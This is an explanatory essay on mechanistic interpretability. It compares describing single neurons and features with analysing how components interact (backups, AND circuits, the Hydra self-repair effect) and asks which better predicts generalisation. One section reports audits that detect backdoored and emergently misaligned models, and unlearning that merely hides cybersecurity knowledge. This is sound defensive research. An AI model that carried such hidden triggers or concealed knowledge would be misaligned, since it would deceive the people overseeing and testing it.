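# Compositional and per-component interpretability: which helps predict how neural networks generalise?

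## What are the two approaches, and what does each try to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned have to look inside it, and they describe what they find in two broad ways.

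Per-component interpretability describes a network's components one at a time, covering what each responds to and what it contributes to the output. A component is any part of the network that a researcher analyses as a unit. Compositional interpretability explains a component by describing how the network computes it from earlier ones.

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, contains a unit that responds to cars. A per-component description of it would run roughly: active when the picture shows a car, and makes the answer "car" more likely. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked at how the same unit depends on earlier layers and found something more specific. Wheels count in the lower part of the unit's field of view and windows in the upper part. On ordinary photographs the two descriptions amount to the same thing. For a photograph of an overturned car they come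 apart: the first would lead one to expect the usual response, the second a weaker one. (This is an inference from the weights, of course, and not a measurement.)

Few people use only one of the two approaches. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, described its method as two steps, first identifying the meaningful building blocks and then describing how they interact. People disagree about how much the first step can explain without the second.

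### The parts of a transformer

Most of the dispute concerns language models, and nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". Each token has a position, and for each position the model maintains a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token alone. Every layer computes updates from the current vectors and adds them on. The running sum is the residual stream:

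final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention blocks + outputs of all MLP blocks

A layer has two kinds of block, attention and multi-layer perceptron (MLP). A final matrix turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into terms and attribute each term to the component that added it. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this, though for any one input it comes close to multiplying every term by the same constant. A more serious problem is that the terms depend on one another. Each block computes its output nonlinearly from the sum of everything earlier blocks added, so a change in one early term can alter many later ones.

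An MLP block works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. The classic choice of function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a vector that is the same for every input and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

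Many current models use a gated version called SwiGLU, in which a neuron takes two weighted sums of the stream, g and u, instead of one. The activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g is strongly negative, the gate is closed and the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever the value of u. When the gate is open, u sets the size and sign of the activation. A gated neuron can therefore have a large negative activation and add the reverse of its vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that promotes the token "John" through negative activations.

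Neurons cannot move information from one position to another. Attention heads do that, several of them in parallel in each layer. From the stream at each position a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

weights = softmax(query · key / √d)

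Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is the conversion function. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the example, a head might carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model must produce the answer.

The query-key part of an attention head determines where the head takes information from, and the output-value part (the value and output matrices together) determines what it passes on. In a one-layer model, each part reduces to a table if one ignores word order. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes both tables. The first lists how strongly each token in the vocabulary attends to every other, and the second lists how attending to a token changes the output scores.

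### Features, and the trouble with single neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect what the model does with that concept.

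The simplest candidate for such a direction is a single neuron, and early researchers mostly looked there. Many neurons responded to one recognisable thing, but others were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that is active for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, and their visualisations gave no sign of a subtle property that these share. Polysemanticity makes it harder to list a network's components, and it interferes even more with tracing computations. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections, and nobody can examine these individually.

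Superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, became the leading explanation for polysemanticity. A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If two features seldom occur together, the slight overlap between their directions causes little interference. Each neuron then helps represent many features, so it looks polysemantic when examined alone.

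Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. The best-known example of superposition is also disputed. *Zoom In* described a car feature in InceptionV1 that is spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now rejects this interpretation and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from the combination of those neurons.

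Right or wrong, the hypothesis gave researchers a reason to look for features somewhere other than in neurons, and the sparse autoencoder became the usual tool. This is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

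f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant vectors. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises total feature activation, so that most entries of f are zero for any given input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of D is a direction, which a researcher can label by reading the texts on which the matching entry of f is large.

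By mid-2024 Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 13 million features, some of which corresponded to particular neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But autoencoders reproduce a model's activations imperfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

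### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism of some behaviour. An especially clear example is the circuit for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that respond to a curved line in one orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. At each point along the curve, the weights are positive from early detectors of a similar orientation and negative from those of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand from this account, and the result behaved much like the original.

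Most circuits are harder to read than that, and researchers test them by intervening in the network while it runs. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and measure how the output changes. They can replace the component's activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its activation on a different input.

The last of these is the basis of activation patching. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of Italy is", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information about which country the prompt names. Sharkey and colleagues note that the test cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

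Cirillo and colleagues patched a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the activation of the first block's MLP with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. This raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the network's answer. Patching only the second block's MLP, or only the third's, also changed the answer. Each of the three MLPs therefore passes the test for causal responsibility, but we can't tell from these single tests what patching two of them together would do.

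Patching also needs a fresh run of the model for every component. Attribution is cheaper. It is a number that estimates how much one component contributed to another, or to the output. In attribution patching the estimate is

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂a) · (a′ − a)

where M is some measure of the output, a is the component's activation on the original input and a′ its activation on the other. Two forward runs and one backward run give the figure for every component at once. The formula takes the slope of M at the original activation and assumes that the slope stays constant. Where the true relation bends, or where the slope for one component depends on the value of another, the estimate will be off.

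*Zoom In* had proposed features and circuits together. It claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that weights connect them into circuits, which researchers could study just as rigorously. It also claimed, with less evidence, that similar features and circuits form in different models. Polysemanticity made circuits harder to study, and much of the later work went into extracting features. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah wrote that superposition would have topped the list of open problems a year earlier, and that there had been very significant progress since.

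Sharkey and colleagues were less optimistic six months later. They objected that feature dictionaries break down the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms but don't describe the mechanisms themselves, and that the field had paid little attention to how the weights compute the structure in the activations. Transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, partly address this objection. Other researchers have gone back to neurons, including Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

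### Generalisation, and the two claims

Generalisation is a network's ability to perform well on inputs it was not trained on. In-distribution inputs are new but resemble the training data, like more photographs from the same collection. Out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the training data. The distinction also applies to explanations, since a researcher may work out a circuit on short English sentences and then want to rely on it for long documents or computer code.

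Perfect accuracy on in-distribution inputs does not determine how a network will behave on other inputs, because many different rules can give the same answers on every in-distribution input and different answers elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Suppose, to simplify, that every fish photograph in a collection shows an angler's hand and that no other photograph does. Then "fish if there are fins" and "fish if there are fingers" both score 100 per cent, and more photographs from the same collection will never distinguish them, but a single photograph of a fish in a river would. The two rules also differ inside the network, because one uses fin detectors and the other uses finger detectors, and in principle a researcher could see that difference before anyone took the river photograph.

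Compositional interpretability is easily confused with compositional generalisation, which is a model's ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements, such as a green horse after seeing horses and green things only separately. Compositional interpretability is a way of explaining models, and researchers can apply it even to models that lack this ability.

Critics of per-component analysis say that it misses interactions. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of two or more components and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that removing either of two attention heads alone leaves the score of the right answer unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 5. A list of the heads' individual effects would show zero for each and miss the drop, which is entirely due to the interaction.

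Supporters of compositional analysis also say that knowing how a network computes later features from earlier ones helps to predict how it will generalise. In defining the field, Sharkey and colleagues say that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They suggest that accurate prediction in new situations is arguably impossible without such knowledge. Their definition states an aspiration, and Cirillo and colleagues, comparing mechanistic methods with older ones, list poor performance under shifts in the data as the limitation of mechanistic methods. The claim about prediction also does not follow from the claim about interactions. Even if descriptions of single components leave out a great deal, what they leave out could be useless for prediction, or hold only for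 the inputs on which it was measured.

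## How far does describing single components get?

A per-component account of a network describes each component separately, and it is useful if the descriptions are short and correct. For years researchers could not write such descriptions for most neurons. In late 2026 several groups reported that they now can, at least for a neuron's strong activations. Their results make the best case so far for studying components one at a time.

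### Early labels, and the low scores of 2023

Researchers used to label a neuron in an image network with a single word. They called it a "water" neuron if the parts of pictures that excited it most overlapped well with the parts that people had marked as water. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, gave each neuron a logical formula instead. Their procedure starts from single concepts, joins them with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the combinations that best match the neuron's behaviour. The measure of the match is intersection over union:

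IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the formula holds) / (area where at least one of these is true)

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* describes each neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which can fit the neuron much better than any single word in it. Despite the paper's title, this is per-component work, because the formulas describe which inputs excite a neuron but not how the network computes its activation.

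Many of the vision neurons detected abstract but coherent concepts, while others were polysemantic. Mu and Andreas took the language neurons from models for natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. These neurons responded to shallow word cues that came from biases in the dataset. Neurons that fired for such cues correlated with worse performance on the task, whereas vision neurons with recognisable concepts correlated with better performance.

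The formulas also gave ordinary users a way to fool the models. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushes the model towards "contradiction". A user can then paste "nobody" into a sentence where it creates no contradiction and expect the answer to change anyway. Mu and Andreas call such inputs "copy-paste" adversarial examples, and the models' behaviour changed in the predicted ways. This is an early and encouraging result for predicting generalisation, because people could use descriptions of single neurons to predict what a model would do on deliberately odd inputs. But the user chooses both the neuron and the edit, so the method could work even in a network where most neurons can't be described, as long as enough of them can.

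The formulas also give no information about what moderate activations mean, because Mu and Andreas fitted them only to each neuron's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted a neuron's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each. How to treat weaker activations is still an open question, and much of the 2026 dispute is about it.

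For language models, the low point came in 2023, with two results that Cammarata recalls. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that used one language model to explain the neurons of another found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Neurons in old vision networks were also hard to interpret. In AlexNet, according to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, neurons are less complete and harder to understand as units than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

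### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata started the OpenAI project himself and now blames the tools and the older architectures for most of the bad scores. In an essay of October 2026 he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two separately.)

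These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how one defines a job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job or three, depending on how weak a response one counts and how broadly one defines a topic. Tools can also introduce errors. One tool, which looked only at the preceding text, reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, but many of these turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". Cammarata puts little weight on the exact number and kept it in partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

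Cammarata cares more about why several things share a neuron. If superposition is the reason, the grouping is close to arbitrary. He instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops during training like a tree, growing new branches from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see two unrelated triggers. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, is active for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

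Branching of this kind would help researchers understand a neuron after the fact more than it would help them predict what the neuron responds to. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense in hindsight, but "iy" has many neighbours, so a researcher who knew only the first stage could hardly have predicted the last. A neuron can therefore respond to things that nobody would have guessed from its main function, even if those things are not an arbitrary mixture.

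The more direct evidence against superposition comes from retraining. InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata applied architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the model's size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks combine unrelated features because they have too few neurons, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises two further findings from Cammarata's essay: layers limited to very few neurons stayed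 interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect this. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer stores features in superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. All layers share one stream but each has its own neurons, so space runs short in the stream. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a recent method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If this is right, some of the earlier disagreement arose because evidence of superposition in the stream was wrongly taken as evidence of superposition in neurons.

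Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly true, because researchers could know the main function of nine neurons in ten without knowing what the network does with them. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

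### Can a description predict when a neuron fires?

The essay gives estimates, while its companion paper reports tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested whether neurons fail as a unit of analysis in any of the ways that people had feared. Neurons might have no identifiable roles, respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description, or be hard to describe exactly enough to predict their activity.

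The first test measured how many activations the model depends on. On every forward pass, the team removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations. The model's loss, which is the average of −log p where p is the probability it gave to each actual next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. With an increase of that size, a loss of 2.00 would become 2.058, and the geometric mean probability of the right token would fall by between 5 and 6 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description can ignore the middle of the range and still cover most of what the neuron does for the model. This also answers part of La Rosa and colleagues' complaint, because the activations that the early formulas left out seem to matter less than one might have thought.

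However, the average doesn't show how the damage was spread across tokens. If the whole rise of 0.058 came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the right answer about 330 times less probability than before. Nothing suggests that the damage was so concentrated, but someone interested in unusual inputs would want to know.

Next the team had AI agents write a plain-language description of each neuron, and used the descriptions in several ways:

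- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and a passage and decided whether the neuron fires there. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The team removed the neuron, put the estimates in its place, and found that they undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.
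- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, and the neuron fired more strongly on it than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these. A judge who knows only that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a recipe or a court ruling, but needs a much more exact description to tell it from a passage about Utah. Simulation asks for more, because the strength of the activation has to be right as well as its presence, and because the score counts only errors that matter to the model:

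share recovered = (L_removed − L_simulated) / (L_removed − L_best)

Here L is the loss in each condition, and L_best is the lowest loss the replacement could have achieved. The 73 per cent figure means that a short description captures most of the useful information in a neuron's strong activations but misses just over a quarter of it.

Synthesis is the most relevant to generalisation, because the text is new and produces activations outside the range the researchers had observed. A description that merely listed features of familiar passages would probably not lead to such activations. But the test only confirms that text matching the description excites the neuron, and can't reveal other kinds of text that would excite it just as much.

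The method behind these results was only partly per-component. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used the output, then grouped cases with similar neighbours into what they call modes. They did not rely on comparing passages, because two that look unrelated can drive a neuron for the same reason. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. Others had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A description of a neuron's modes can be used on its own once written, but the researchers identified those modes by following connections. Their success therefore supports both treating neurons as units and studying composition.

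### What neurons add to the residual stream

Most labels describe what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, whose work Anthropic published, instead asked what each neuron adds to the residual stream. This is easier in one respect, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, whereas many different inputs can make it fire.

Their "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but has a single function when judged by its output. It contributes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description doesn't mention "John" because it covers only what activates the neuron.

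To read an output vector one needs to translate it into words. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced a few months before. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a vector directly by the matrix that produces the token scores, as though no layers came in between. The J-lens allows for those layers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines it with a matrix for each layer ℓ:

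J_ℓ = average of ∂Z/∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t

In this formula h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and Z is the sum of the final residual vectors over all positions in the prompt. The matrix J_ℓ holds the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the model's final state, at the current position and later ones. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the score that a neuron's output vector w gives to token v is then

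score(v) = W_v · J_ℓ w

where W_v is the row for v in the output matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are a reading of what the neuron contributes.

The J-lens suits a per-component list because it averages across contexts to give each neuron a single reading. If later layers use the same vector one way in a recipe and another way in a legal contract, the J-lens blends the two uses. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, computes a separate matrix for each cluster of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings, but it still combines the remaining clusters into one matrix per layer.

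With the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In those cases, a single vector mixed both concepts. A neuron's positive and negative poles add opposite vectors, which can stand for different concepts, but a neuron is never at both poles in the same place, so it doesn't contribute those two concepts at once.

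They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them, so one dictionary seems to be enough for most of the model. Earlier work had suggested that each layer represents things in its own way, which would require a separate dictionary for every layer.

Facts were harder to tie to single neurons. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, so the list has no single entry for a given fact. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, with several interpretable paths leading to the same answer.

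Understanding individual neurons may not be enough to predict a model's behaviour when several paths lead to the same answer, because even an accurate label for each neuron would not show which ones the model could do without. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines this redundancy in pre-trained models from three families. It tests every subset of a group of neurons of the kind that researchers present as the basis of an answer, and finds that more than one subset can be enough to produce it. The results also depend on the type of ablation. Setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their activations with those from other inputs, even though the neurons were the same.

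### Detection, steering and auditing

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tried using their list of readable neurons for safety tasks. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected from the list, without further training, based on the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens readings.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. So a neuron's label is accurate enough to act on. The comparison with classifiers is harder to interpret, because training on examples from the task gives classifiers an advantage that may shrink on text unlike those examples.

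The auditing work comes closer to the question of generalisation. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model, one trained further for a purpose, with the same neuron before finetuning. They used models with known hidden problems. Some had backdoors, meaning that a particular trigger sets off unwanted behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they have no visible connection with that trait. They found that finetuning reused the functions that neurons had acquired in the original training, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, in some cases from the weights alone. A backdoor is a good test because ordinary inputs will not reveal it, and here the auditor could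 use the model's internals to detect a problem with inputs they had not tried.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The models they examined scored lower on a set of cybersecurity questions after such training. Their analysis of neurons suggests that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, with a mechanism resembling a backdoor. Hidden knowledge could well reappear on different prompts, though someone relying only on the test scores would predict that it would not.

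Both cases start by comparing two versions of a model, which narrows the search to neurons that finetuning has affected. An auditor who has only one version and no idea where to look has many more neurons to check.

### Larger models need more neurons

The length of the list depends on the model. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and calculated how many neurons had to stay active on each token.

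The results can support either side. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold (36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20). It rose in the other dense families too, dense models being those without a router:

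| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are consistent with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, since a model could have 286,000 active neurons with one clear job each. inneratom-ai measured sparsity and plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure. The rise in numbers is a bigger problem for someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour from the list. 14,000 active neurons form about 98 million pairs that might interact, and 286,000 form about 41 billion. The pairs would not matter if the neurons' contributions simply added up.

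The group also questions the original figure. Besides the experts that the router picks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. inneratom-ai estimates that this rule keeps about 18 per cent of active neurons once the shared expert is counted. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12 per cent are enough to stay within the same loss. That is still a small minority, and I see no reason to doubt the basic finding of sparsity.

 

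Expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them, so the router may account for some of that selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. *The Expert Strikes Back* provides similar evidence by testing how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few neurons. It finds that expert neurons are consistently less polysemantic than those of dense models, and that the gap widens as the router becomes more selective. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model, and Qwen3-32B is dense, so his audit does not depend on a router. But the detection and simulation scores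 come from a mixture-of-experts model, and dense models might do worse on them.

### Which texts should count as a test?

A description of a component can only be as general as the texts used to produce it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts that the work of Tigges and colleagues is careful and asks which prompts and documents it used. People took up interpretability largely because models do unexpected things in unexpected situations, and a theory that explains familiar text well may be of little help in those situations. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt alone would.

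The 95 per cent detection score concerns when a neuron fires, not what the model does next, so it doesn't show whether this standard is met. The harder cases that testingthewaters suggests would be more informative. They include gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A neuron whose main role is clear in ordinary prose might respond to a string of random words because of one of its weaker, secondary roles. If many neurons did so at once, activations that were previously safe to ignore might matter.

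In-context learning, where a model picks up a new pattern from the prompt, is also difficult to explain by describing single neurons. In testingthewaters's example, a researcher invents a random process with hidden states, shows the model a list of recent observations and asks for the next one. The process did not exist when the model was trained, so no neuron can have learned to represent it during training. Even if every neuron's description were accurate, the answer would still depend on how the model combined the observations in the prompt.

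## What is missed when components are studied one at a time?

Even with a short, accurate description of every component in a model, a researcher could mispredict the model's behaviour if the effect of one component depended on what the others were doing. Critics of per-component interpretability say such dependence is common.

### Backups and ANDs

Let Δ(A) be the amount by which the score for the right answer falls when a researcher removes component A, and let Δ(AB) be the fall when A and B both go. The interaction of A and B is

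I(A,B) = Δ(AB) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

If it is zero, the two effects add. The table shows three simple networks that normally score 5 and drop to 0 when the behaviour fails completely.

| Arrangement | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Backups (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| AND (the behaviour needs both) | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The individual effects of the backups add up to zero, while those of the parts of the AND add up to 10, twice the largest drop possible. Removing components one at a time therefore understates the importance of backups and overstates the importance of the parts of an AND.

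Interactions can also involve more than two components. If any one of three is enough, removing one or two of them does nothing and removing all three costs 5. Every pair has an interaction of zero, so even a researcher who tested all the pairs would miss the backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a general formula, which for three components is

Δ(ABC) = Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C)

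A thousand components have 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples, so exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical.

A researcher can tell backups from an AND with less work by taking one component out of a working run and putting it alone into a failing run. If the components are backups, taking one out changes nothing, but putting one in restores the behaviour. If they form an AND, taking one out breaks the behaviour, and putting one in does not restore it. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined the two tests on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They sorted the connections in the circuit into ANDs, ORs (backups) and adders, whose inputs simply sum. The inputs to an OR almost always did the same job, while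 the inputs to an AND usually did different jobs.

Adders contributed far more to the output than ANDs or ORs did, which supports studying components separately. But the share of each type depended heavily on the search method, so we can't infer from these results how much of the network is additive.

If a head acted independently of the rest of the model, taking it out and putting it in would give the same score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the two scores is an interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. The researchers ranked GPT-2 small's heads by each score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary-and-John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt just swapped the names,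 and 0.509 when the prompts differed more. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, it fell to 0.15.

They also derive a limit on the size of this interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

Curvature here means how far the later computation departs from a straight line. Both changes are small when the prompts are nearly identical, so a researcher who compares only such prompts will find little interaction between the components and may wrongly expect them to act independently on more varied inputs.

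Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched all 144 heads at once on the Mary-and-John task, which lowered the score by 3.68. Patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it more, which no one would expect from measuring each head's effect separately.

### Self-repair

Backups first attracted wide attention because two measurements disagreed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the top answer, and then how far the score fell when they removed the layer. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. This was puzzling because removing a layer also disrupts any later layers that use its output, so the fall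 should have been at least as large as the direct contribution.

This happened because later layers compensated. When the team removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The compensation was usually only partial. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

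Gong and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 small. In the Mary-and-John task, three "name mover" heads play a large part in producing the right name, which scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, but the effects of removing each head alone add up to only 0.67. About half of the drop therefore comes from interactions between heads. For a random set of heads of the same size, the individual effects added up to roughly the combined effect, so strong interactions may be confined to particular groups.

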